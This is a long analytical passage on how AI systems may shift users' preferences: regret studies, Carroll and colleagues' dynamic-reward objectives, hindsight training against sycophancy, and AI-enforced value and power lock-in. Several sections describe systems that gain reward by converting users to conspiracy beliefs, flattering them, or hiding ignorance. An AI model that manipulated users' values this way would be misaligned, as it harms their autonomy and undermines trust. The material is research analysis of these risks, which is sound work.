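The 0.018% of conversations with signs of distorted action doesn't measure how many people came to regret relying on Claude, because the researchers examined each conversation separately and could detect regret only if the user expressed it before that conversation ended. Someone who sends a message on Monday and regrets it on Friday may start a new conversation, complain to a friend or say nothing. Regret about leaving a husband or changing career might take years to develop, and by then the user may not remember what part Claude played.

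Sharma and colleagues therefore think that their figures are probably too low. That seems right for regret, but the figures could also be too high as a measure of what Claude caused. People also regret messages they send to former partners without AI help, and we can't tell from the logs what these users would have written by themselves. Rating errors also matter a great deal for something so rare. If the classifier wrongly found signs of distorted action in one conversation in 10,000, those errors would account for more than half of the 0.018%. The researchers found that over 95% of their classifiers' ratings were within one severity level of human ratings, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

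To measure later regret, researchers would have to record what people valued before they relied on the assistant, then ask them about particular decisions months or years afterwards. They would also need a comparison group who made similar decisions without AI. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, randomised trials and studies that follow people across many conversations.

### When a lack of regret proves little

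Companies and governments will probably be tempted to cite low regret as evidence that an AI service is good for people. That evidence is weaker if the service can reduce regret without improving anything else.

Suppose 10% of people who receive a good service later regret it, and 60% of people who receive a bad one do. A council is 50% confident that its service is good. If it picks a resident at random and finds that he has no regrets, its confidence should rise to about 69%. Now suppose the service, whether good or bad, also shapes its users' values so that three-quarters of those who would have regretted it no longer do. Only 2.5% of people then regret a good service and 15% regret a bad one, so the resident's lack of regret should raise the council's confidence to only about 53%.

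If the resident does regret the service, the council should become about 86% confident that it is bad, with or without the influence, because people are still six times as likely to regret a bad service as a good one. The influence therefore makes a resident's satisfaction much weaker evidence that the service is good, without weakening regret as evidence that it is bad. A survey of many residents could still help if the council knew how strong the influence was. If it didn't, it could easily mistake a bad service with 15% regret for a good one, since 15% is much closer to the 10% it would expect of a good service than to the 60% it would expect of a bad one.

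The evidence so far does not show that ordinary AI systems have anything like this much influence. Teng's chatbot was instructed to persuade, the effect Rahman found soon faded, and the conversations that Sharma and colleagues found most worrying were rare. But people's values can change greatly over many years, and a study lasting a few weeks cannot rule out that AI systems will contribute to those changes.

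The council could protect itself by not relying on regret alone. It might survey residents of two districts about what they care about, then introduce the service in one district and keep the caseworkers in the other. If after three years the district with the service has twice as many wrongful refusals as the other, but its residents have come to mind each refusal half as much, the two districts might report the same amount of regret. A count of the refusals would reveal the difference, and the earlier survey would show that residents used to consider it important. Neither would show that the residents were wrong to change their minds. They might have learned that faster payments prevent more evictions than the refusals cause, which would be a good reason to mind less. To find out, the council would have to ask them why they changed their minds and check whether what they said about evictions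 was true.

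## Which of a user's changing preferences should an AI system serve?

Alice told her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, but now she wants it to order a burger. If she is just tired and hungry, she gave the instruction for times like this, and the assistant should probably refuse. If she has thought it over and would now rather enjoy her food than live a little longer, refusing would hold her to values she has given up. The assistant's designer has to choose in advance, for a great many users, what the system will try to maximise, and the easiest way for the system to satisfy Alice may then be to change what she wants.

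Carroll and colleagues, who came up with the Alice example, modeled such cases mathematically and compared eight objectives a designer might choose, all of which fail in some cases.

### A model in which the user can change

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the system takes an action, and a new state follows, perhaps partly by chance. A reward function gives each step a score. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total score. The reward function is supposed to express what the user wants, and it never changes.

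In a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, it can change. The model has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩. S is the set of possible states of the world, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of states of mind the user might be in. R contains a separate reward function for each state of mind θ. T gives the probability of what comes next:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

The user's next state of mind, θₜ₊₁, can depend on the system's action, aₜ, so what the system does today can affect how the user scores things tomorrow. The same event can also get more than one score. Alice might now give −5 to a burger delivered next month, and next month she might give it 5.

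Here θ represents a person's state of mind, which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so it can change without her preferences changing in the strict sense. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because current methods for learning what people want can't reliably separate a person's preferences from her mistakes or hunger. They agree that it would be strange to say someone's reward function had changed when she had only learned a new fact.

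A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every state of mind the user could reach. Alice's situation is ambiguous if her earlier self ranks refusing the burger highest and her later self ranks ordering it highest. A designer could add Alice's state of mind to the description of the world and use a single reward function, but would still have to decide which self's scores to put into it.

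### When changing the user pays

In another of their examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to normal. When normal, Bob rates each time the system shows him the theories at −100, including times when he would already believe them. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates each of those times at +100.

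Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives its actions as they happen, and that in his normal state he gives 10 to being left alone. The first act of influence subtracts 100 from the total, because Bob is still in his normal state when it happens. Each later one adds 100.

| Steps | Influence Bob every time | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

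Influence therefore pays from the third step onwards, although Bob was strongly against it at the start.

The normal Bob might hate becoming a conspiracy theorist more than −100 suggests, but even if he scored the first step at −1,000, influencing him would still produce a higher total over thirteen or more steps. He could raise the figure again for longer periods, and the conspiracy theorist could raise his own in reply. The model provides no way to tell which of them is exaggerating. Someone might instead accept the result and say that Bob is better off converted, but that would require treating one Bob's 100 as equal to the other's, and Pettigrew's weighted average faces the same difficulty.

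Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for users who can change once and can't change back. If the changed user would give higher long-run average scores than the system could get from the unchanged user, then a system that adds up scores in this way and plans far enough ahead will change the user. They say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it makes the user's mind develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

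Making systems plan less far ahead is not a reliable solution. It would protect Bob, but a news service that looks only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, which gets clicks now but lowers people's opinion of the service later. A service that plans further ahead can take that loss into account, and YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. In one example from Carroll and his colleagues, influencing the user is worthwhile for the system only if it plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead.

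### Eight objectives

One of the eight objectives adds up the scores Bob gives at the time. To write down the others, let R(*k*, *t*) be the score that the user in state of mind *k* gives to step *t*. The user's state of mind goes from θ₀ at the start to θₕ after *h* steps.

The table also shows what Derek's assistant should do under each objective in the "writer's curse", an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing to pursue it. His assistant could motivate him to start writing, but he would dislike being a poet once he became one.

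| Objective | What the system maximises, on average | Bob, if normal at first | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, *t*) | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Σₜ R(θₕ, *t*) | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R(θ₀, *t*) | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σₖ P(θₜ = *k*, if the system does nothing) × R(*k*, *t*) | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
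| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, *t*), using only policies that leave the development of θ as it would have been | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, *t*) for the current step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(θ*, *t*) for one chosen state of mind θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: every *k* must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

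Real-time reward is based on the idea that the person living through a moment is the best judge of it, much as Bykvist thinks people should judge each possible life by how they would feel while leading it. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks do something similar, since people click according to what they want at the time. A system with this objective would treat Derek sensibly, but it would also convert Bob.

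Initial reward seems to give the system no reason to change a user's preferences, because later preferences never count, but it can also preserve harmful ones. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and if he stops believing the theories, it will draw him back in. Asking him again each year wouldn't necessarily help, because by then he would want more of the same. Carroll and colleagues have the same worry about a therapy chatbot that learns its goals from a patient who currently endorses unhealthy ways of thinking.

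Derek's case is worse, because an assistant that maximizes initial reward changes his preferences and then ignores the new ones. Derek is ambitious at first and wants poetry, so the assistant makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him for as long as it runs. He now gives every step −10. The objective would recommend the same policy if he gave every step −10,000, since it counts only the scores his earlier self would give. A currentist who looked only at Derek's preferences on the first day would have to agree with that policy. Most people would think an assistant should let him stop after a miserable year.

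A cooking video game shows how real-time and initial reward can fail in opposite directions. A robot and a human player make soup together, and the player comes to enjoy whichever job she does. At first she only likes carrying plates. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so she would have more to enjoy if she liked carrying onions. Under real-time reward, the robot has an incentive to block her way to the plates until she gives up and starts on the onions. Under initial reward, it has an incentive to keep her away from the onions, even when she could help by picking one up, because she might come to like them.

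Natural shifts reward uses the preferences the user would have had at each point without the system. This lets people change their minds naturally, so it causes no problem for the normal Bob. But Derek would lose his ambition to be a poet only by becoming one, which he would never do without his assistant. The assistant therefore makes him a poet. If someone would naturally have drifted into unhealthy thinking, the system serves that thinking.

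Under constrained real-time reward, the system may satisfy the user's current preferences but must not change how they develop in any way. This protects both men, but an AI tutor that followed the rule could never get a pupil interested in history. In most of the examples, the only policy the rule allows is to do nothing.

A system with myopic reward ignores the future, so it can't plan to change a user's preferences for later reward. It can still change them by accident, as the clickbait example shows, and it can't do work that requires planning.

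Privileged reward requires the designer to decide which state of mind is the right one, such as that of an idealised user who is well informed and free of bias. The objective is sound if the designer chooses well, but how to choose is the original problem. It can also have an unintended result, because privileging Derek's ambition will lead to Derek losing that ambition.

### Serving the final verdict

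Final reward is the objective closest to minimising later regret. It scores the whole history by what the user thinks at the end, on the reasonable assumption that people usually judge better in hindsight. But it puts no limit on how the system may influence that final judgement. In Bob's case, the system can change it in one step. If the system converts him, he later scores that step 100, compared with 10 if it leaves him alone. Final reward ignores the −100 he would have given the conversion beforehand.

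The system can exploit the timing of Derek's judgment. The best policy keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop. His old ambition returns in time for him to look back on his years as a poet and approve of them, although he disliked them while they lasted.

Seeking approval is slightly different from avoiding regret, since the normal Bob, left alone, has nothing to regret either. A system that aimed only to avoid regret would therefore be indifferent between leaving him alone and converting him, but it would have a reason to change him once something had gone wrong. Suppose an assistant gave Alice bad advice about her diet. It could spend a month helping her repair the damage, or an afternoon persuading her that the damage doesn't matter. Either would remove her regret, but persuading her would take less time.

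According to Carroll and colleagues, the usual way of training chatbots resembles final reward, because people compare answers after reading them. A chatbot can do well in these comparisons by being useful, but also by flattering people or hiding what it doesn't know. The resemblance is loose, since people seldom change much in the time it takes to read two answers and choose one. It would be closer if developers trained systems on what people say after months of use.

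### Giving every self a veto

ParetoUD, which Carroll and his colleagues devised, avoids choosing between selves. The letters "UD" stand for "unambiguously desirable". A policy π passes if, for every state of mind *k* that the user could reach,

expected Σₜ R(*k*, *t*) under π ≥ expected Σₜ R(*k*, *t*) if the system does nothing.

The designer picks a policy that passes, provided no other passing policy would be better for some of the user's possible selves and worse for none. The system may still change the user, but only in ways that none of his possible selves would object to.

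Under this rule, no self can complain that the system made things worse by that self's own standards, but the system may be able to do very little. The normal Bob gives −100 to a single act of influence, so the rule permits only inaction. The system could also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so that possible self has a veto too, even if he never exists. If he would object to lessons in critical thinking, the system can't offer them to the normal Bob.

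In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in practice. Carroll and colleagues had already called this the rule's main drawback and suggested that if no action satisfies the rule, developers may need to reconsider building the system.

The rule also depends on what "doing nothing" means. In the burger example, if it means that the assistant doesn't place the order, the earlier Alice can veto ordering. If it means that the assistant never existed, Alice would have phoned the restaurant herself, so ordering for her passes because it leaves neither Alice worse off than she would have been. Carroll and his colleagues intend the second meaning, but they admit that such a baseline is hard to specify in practice.

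### Training on hindsight

Developers usually train chatbots on ratings that people give before they learn how the advice worked out, which can teach a system to raise false hopes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation instead. After the assistant gives advice, another model simulates what the user does and what happens as a result, and the evaluator rates the advice only after seeing the outcome. If the assistant says that a television has a feature it lacks, the simulated customer buys it, discovers the truth and gives a bad rating.

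Two small Llama models were trained to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses, using 10,000 simulated comparisons for each task. A larger Llama model played both the customer and the simulator. In the shopping task, each customer had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the customer, and buying a product that failed the requirement was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1.

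When one of the models was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the value of the purchases averaged −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the value of the purchases to 0.18. When the small assistant did its own, less accurate simulation, the purchases were still worth 0.12.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the other model, trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met their requirement, rated the assistant again, and decided whether to return the product.

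| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both assistants equally well at first, so their first ratings did not predict how much regret would follow. The effect is large, but the setting was artificial. Participants chose their questions from a short menu, the replies were written beforehand, and nobody had to keep and use a television.

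More importantly, nobody's preferences changed. A shopper who needed 8K resolution before the conversation still needed it afterwards, and regretted the purchase because of a fact he had learned. The user's preferences also stay fixed in the theory behind the method. Hindsight training therefore deals with the kind of regret that the standard theory of choice could already handle. It would not protect Bob, because a long enough simulation would turn him into a satisfied conspiracy theorist who would rate the system highly.

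The argument for long simulations also assumes that preferences are fixed. Liang and colleagues prove that the more steps the evaluator sees, the closer hindsight ratings come to the user's true utility. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and each step counts for 10% less than the one before, the possible error in comparing two policies falls from about 3.1 after 10 steps to 0.05 after 50. But if the user is changing, extra steps also give the system more time to influence the person rating it, so the user judges with more knowledge of the outcomes but less independence from the system.

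A designer could instead show the simulated future to Alice as she is now and ask what she thinks of it. This would correct her factual mistakes without letting a changed Alice be the judge. It is still initial reward, but with better information, so it might still make Derek a poet, although a vivid simulation of his misery could dissuade him. If Paul is right about transformative experiences, no simulation could show him what that life would be like.

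Nobody appears to have published a test of hindsight training, or of the eight objectives, on the leading AI models of 2026. The nearest evidence is Sharma and colleagues' test of one preference model, which was fairly reassuring. Tomašev and colleagues extend the problem from one user to a population, but only in simulation. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes a proposal by Klassen and colleagues to judge how satisfied each party is over a course of events instead of after single answers. A designer could treat Alice's successive selves as the parties, so that a self who had lost several times would have a stronger claim the next time. The designer would still have to decide how much stronger, which brings back the problem of weights.

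### What the scores leave out

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores it at +100 and would want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Diana's case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people think the trainer should nudge Diana and the system should leave Bob alone, but no objective that depends only on the scores and how they change can yield both recommendations.

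Someone could reply that the trainer should leave Diana alone too, because a tired adult is entitled to her evening on the sofa. That position is consistent, but it would rule out much of what people want from tutors, therapists and trainers. Treating Diana and Bob differently requires information that the scores don't contain.

Social roles could partly settle which preferences a system should serve. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and two colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow the norms appropriate to their role, and that the people with a stake in those norms should negotiate them. A specialised system would follow the standards of its task, and a general assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. Diana signed up for a personal trainer, whose job includes nudging reluctant people, but nobody asks a news feed to change their view of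 the world. A good assistant might remind Alice of her earlier instruction and ask whether she wants to cancel it, but it wouldn't soothe her worries about her health just to make her easier to please.

This role-based approach seems closer to how people help one another than any of the eight objectives. Carroll and colleagues similarly observe that people help friends whose preferences change, in ways most of us find acceptable, without a theory of what is best. But roles don't settle every case. If Alice confirms that she wants the burger, a waiter would bring it and a dietician might argue, and it is unclear which of them a general assistant should resemble. The norms for human trainers also developed for people with a few dozen clients each. An AI trainer with millions of users could change what a whole society expects of a trainer, and so influence the negotiation that was supposed to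 govern it.

Another approach is to ask how a preference changed. Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change. Derek might be happy to lose his love of poetry through writing it, but not through an assistant flattering him into a different career. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express this distinction directly, because its users score actions and outcomes, not the change from one state of mind to another. They suggest adding scores for such changes. This would help when a user's views about how he should change are fairly stable. But a thorough enough influence could alter those views too, which is the problem Pettigrew found with using people's preferences about their preferences.

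Kanwal and Tran don't rely on the user's word alone. In *Constructive Alignment*, they propose that a system should try to improve the user's well-being, but only by policies that meet five constraints:

- It should not set the user's short-term wants and long-term values against each other more than a certain amount.
- The user, as she is at the end, should not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
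- The system should not move her preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have been.
- It should not make her more mistaken about facts that shape her preferences.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The constraint about dissatisfaction at the end tests for regret, and on its own it would allow Bob's conversion. The constraint about facts would prevent the conversion if the conspiracy theories are false, but would still let the trainer nudge Diana. So the constraints can treat the two cases differently, because they depend on more than the scores. They help less when a system changes someone's values without misleading her. If the city's AI service gradually made residents care less about talking to a person, they might have no false beliefs and be content at the end. The limit on influence would then be the main protection.

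That limit is hard to set. A designer applies it by measuring the gap between the preferences the user is expected to have with the system and those she is expected to have under some baseline. Kanwal and Tran cap both the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps over time. They describe the first cap as a limit on speed, but it applies to the whole gap, so it would also stop slow drift. The second cap counts a lasting change again at every step. Suppose a tutor moves a pupil's preferences 0.1 towards mathematics, on some scale, and the change lasts 100 weeks. With weekly steps, the gaps add up to 10. If an app moves his preferences 0.3 towards gambling for 10 weeks, the gaps add up to only 3, so a cap of 5 on the sum would allow the app and forbid the tutor.

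A different baseline could correct this. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one, so that a love of mathematics that a human tutor would also have inspired does not count as influence. They accept that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable for someone whose preferences already reflect an addiction, since helping her might mean changing what she wants. In both cases, the designer has to decide which changes would be good for the user before measuring how much the system has changed her.

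## Does the expected disapproval of later generations count against locking in values?

When an AI assistant changes what one person wants, other people can still notice and object, but the same influence on a whole society might leave nobody to object. Many of the people who live with the result may not have been born when somebody decides to allow it. Suppose a national government copies the city's AI benefits service, then puts AI systems in charge of enforcing its constitution, with orders to resist any change to it. Later generations may think this was wrong. The older Pyotr was the young Pyotr's later self, but the people who made this decision will mostly be dead by then, so those who disapprove will be other people.

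### Values, power and dependence

Writers on AI use "lock-in" for several outcomes. A lock-in of values occurs when a narrow set of values becomes dominant and others have very little chance of replacing it. A lock-in of power keeps the same person, party, company or country in charge. A lock-in of dependence occurs when people rely on a technology so heavily that they can no longer manage without it.

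Later disapproval looks different in each case. If the city depends on its AI service, residents may hate it and complain often, but they will have no caseworkers to go back to. If a ruling party has entrenched itself, people may disapprove but be afraid to say so. After a lock-in of values, hardly anyone will disapprove. One outcome can also lead to another, as when a company uses people's dependence on its service to gain political power.

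In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill uses this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He prefers it to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, because that would exclude societies whose rulers could change them but never will. The uncertainty-based definition also makes lock-in a matter of degree.

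### How AI could make values and power last

Past rulers could not control the future for long because they died, their successors had different values, and institutions drifted from their founders' aims. MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, might remove these limits.

MacAskill imagines a single dominant power that wants its constitution to last. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal. It designs its AI police and soldiers to obey the constitution and to turn to this AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As the working systems learn, the power reloads the original AGI to check that their goals have not changed. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts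 of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty similarly if each could inspect the other's systems.

People might last too. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind onto computers in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Even mortal rulers could pass on their values more reliably than before, because most new minds would probably be AI systems, and their makers would choose what the systems wanted. People might also learn to edit their own minds. A religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt his faith, and a party loyalist could make himself unable to doubt the party.

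MacAskill also expects fewer of the shocks that used to bring regimes down. Inventions would become rarer once people had discovered nearly everything they could. A world government would have no foreign rivals. If groups settled other star systems and found them easy to defend, the first division of territory might last indefinitely.

Nobody would need all these powers at the start. Leaders who could hold on for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". This works only if the risk of losing power falls quickly enough from one term to the next. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each term, however long it is. They would have about a 35% chance of lasting ten terms, or 10,230 years, and their chance of survival would keep falling towards zero with further terms. If the risk instead halved with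 each new term, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control from people. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. As a rough illustration, suppose the future is now equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. The variance would fall by a third if, by 2100, the odds had moved to about 79 to 21 in favour of either value. The estimate therefore implies that this century matters a great deal, but that most of the uncertainty will remain. MacAskill bases it on his own judgement rather than calculating it from a model.

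### Reasons to doubt that values will stay fixed

MacAskill argues that values could be locked in even though they have changed throughout history, often against the wishes of powerful people. He compares them to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison shows only that this change could stop. His better argument is that specific causes of change, such as the deaths of rulers, may disappear.

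Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, discuss MacAskill's claim that values tend to be flexible at first and rigid later. Early Christians, for example, might have adopted various attitudes to infanticide, but the one they settled on stayed fixed for well over a thousand years. Persson and Savulescu agree that values could lock in, but they doubt that the whole world will lock in longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, because people care more about themselves, their families and the near future.

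They also argue that doing harm is much easier than doing good. A driver could kill many people in a crowd on any day, but could hardly ever save as many. Complex systems work only if many parts work together, so an accident is more likely to damage them than to improve them. If that is right, an unplanned lock-in would probably be bad.

Other critics doubt the mechanisms. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that immortality would not be enough to keep values stable. This seems right for anyone who doesn't edit their own mind, since people change a good deal even in an ordinary lifetime. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. He called his discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in*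 later provided a much fuller argument, but nobody has tested the arrangement it describes.

The arrangement also requires its designers to give an AGI exactly the goal they intend, which developers cannot yet do reliably. A constitution also has to be applied to situations its writers never imagined. The original AGI's rulings on these might become absurd if it relied only on what it knew when it was trained, but its interpretation could drift if it kept learning. Lock-in of values through AI is therefore possible but far from certain. Lock-in of power or dependence may come sooner because it does not require anyone to preserve a set of values exactly.

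### Are people's ideas already narrowing?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that values and beliefs could also lock in without anyone intending it. Developers train chatbots on what people say, people pick up ideas from the chatbots, and developers train new chatbots on what those people say. A chatbot may repeat a woman's weak hunch back to her after learning it from her and people like her. If she takes this for an independent opinion, she counts her own evidence twice and becomes too confident.

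Their mathematical model has one AI system and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same number. Each person regularly gets a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, and each person combines that report with their own measurements. Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person's stated belief and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI, where 1 means taking a belief at face value and 0 means ignoring it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will almost certainly settle on a wrong answer if

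(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The group will find the right answer if the number of people multiplied by both trust levels is less than 1. With 100 people, the threshold is reached when both kinds of trust are 0.1. If both are 0.095, the product is about 0.9 and the group finds the truth, but if both are 0.105, the product is about 1.1 and the group becomes certain of something false.

The result explains how a group with plenty of good evidence could still go wrong. But it depends on people never realising that the AI is repeating their own views. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people can check facts, that AI systems can learn from sources other than users, and that people may trust each voice less as the group grows. More importantly, the model concerns a number with a correct value, so it cannot show how a society would lock in a moral view.

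A simulation by Qiu and colleagues came closer to this. They had a small language model play 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline would be good for young people. The same model played an expert who, unknown to the others, only summarised their opinions. After 200 rounds of consulting the expert, opinions on each of the four topics had clustered near one end of the scale. On one topic, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. However, the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the expert, and language models may be easier to persuade than people.

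Qiu and colleagues also examined 837,989 real conversations held over a year between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured how varied people's messages were, focusing on ideas related to morality, politics or religion. On their main measure, variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. They then looked at the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. If newer versions feed people's ideas back to them, variety should start to fall faster on those dates, and on the main measure it did each time.

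Other measures gave less consistent results. Among the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of new versions was a drop in variety on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred. People could also write about fewer subjects while disagreeing about them as much as before. A change counts as lock-in only if it is hard to reverse, and a year of data from models that are now old cannot show that. The study gives researchers a reason to look for this feedback in newer systems, but it isn't evidence that anyone's values have locked in.

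### Dependence that is already forming

Evidence of dependence is more direct. *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a paper by Kim, Lee and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that relying too heavily on AI erodes people's skills and leaves them exposed if the systems fail or an enemy tampers with them. It argues that this is already happening to individuals, societies and countries, and that a geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. The argument relies on scenarios, which can show how dependence might spread but not how far it already has.

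Communications of the ACM describes a 2025 study of doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. The Week's *'Deskilling'* reports two criticisms of the study. It was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the decline, and it did not track whether individual doctors got worse.

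Letting a skill fade can also be reasonable. In *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling*, Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo (2025) analyse someone who sometimes has AI and sometimes has to do a task alone. Whether she should use AI whenever she can or do the work herself even when AI is available depends on how often the task comes up, how fast her skill fades and how often she has access to AI. A city whose benefits service almost never fails might sensibly let its caseworkers' skills fade, but a country that could lose all its AI services in a war has much more reason to keep people in practice.

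Predicted disapproval is useful in cases of dependence on AI, because people who become dependent can still recognise what they have lost. If forecasters expect a later generation to blame its grandparents for letting every benefits office lose the ability to work without AI, they have probably identified a real harm. They can look for its cause and weigh the harm in the decision now.

### What a later generation could complain about

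People who say that future generations will condemn a decision may mean that the decision is a mistake, that it is unjust, or that nobody has the right to make it for those who come later.

Expected disapproval can be evidence of error, like advice from Arntzenius's better-informed friend. People in 2100 will know how the AI-enforced constitution turned out, and they may have heard moral arguments that nobody has thought of yet. The dominant values of the eighteenth century permitted slavery, and people who foresaw its condemnation would have had good reason to reconsider those values. But a generation is not wiser just because it comes later, so its disapproval is evidence of error to the extent that it comes from better information or reasoning. If forecasters expected the people of 2100 to disapprove of religious tolerance because a persecuting sect had come to power, this would hardly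 count against tolerance today.

A claim of justice rests on what a decision does to people's interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, people alive now can damage later generations' circumstances and even shape what they want, a power later generations can never have over people alive now. Some philosophers hold that a right belongs only to someone who can choose to enforce or waive it, so people who don't yet exist have no rights against anyone alive today. Others think that rights protect interests, so future people have rights now because they will have interests that present actions can harm. On this view, someone who buries a bomb wrongs the person it injures a century later. The second view is more plausible, since small children have rights but cannot enforce or waive them either.

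However, a generation's disapproval is only a rough sign of injustice. People may resent a sacrifice that was fair to ask of them, or accept an unjust arrangement because they have never known anything else. On this view, the harm to a generation's interests is what counts against a lock-in, whether or not its members complain.

The claim to self-government is different because a later generation could make it even if the decision was wise and did them no harm. In a 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not burden the next. He compared the relation between generations to that between independent nations. From a table of deaths, he calculated that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up and concluded that every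 law, constitution and public debt should expire after 19 years.

Jefferson anticipated the reply that later generations are free to repeal any law they dislike. He thought the power of repeal wasn't enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can keep a law in force after most people have turned against it.

Early in 1790, Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* that the living own the earth only in its natural state and owe something for the improvements the dead have made. He added that some debts, such as those for repelling an invasion, benefit people not yet born. If all laws expired together, he argued, nobody's property would be secure, and people would fight over which laws should replace the old ones. He preferred to infer that people consent to existing laws if they do not object. Without such tacit consent, he thought, nobody who had grown up under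 majority rule would be bound by it.

Agmon (2016), in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, argues that Jefferson's plan fails by its own standard. Someone who came of age a year after one of the votes would live for 18 years under laws nobody had asked her to accept. Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, goes further, arguing that full self-determination for future generations is impossible because whatever people do now will affect them. He recommends "reflective paternalism" and institutions that bring future people's interests into present decisions.

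These objections defeat Jefferson's 19-year rule, but not his complaint about repeal. An AI system that enforced a constitution could block change far more effectively than any faction. Madison's answer would not justify such a system, because silence is a sign of consent only if people are able to object. If the AI police prevented objections, or if somebody had designed the citizens never to object, their silence would not be evidence that they consented.

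### People who owe their existence to the decision

A woman in 2100 who complains that the lock-in made her life worse would probably never have existed without it. Everyone grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived at a slightly different time, they would almost certainly have had a different child. Large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an estimate that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births. A decision to put AI in charge of a constitution would affect many more lives.

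This is the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* illustrates it with Parfit's case of a community that uses up its natural resources. People live slightly better for two centuries, and much worse after that, than if the community had conserved them. The choice seems wrong, but the people who live worse would not have existed if the community had chosen conservation. Their lives are still worth living, so it is hard to say that the choice made any of them worse off.

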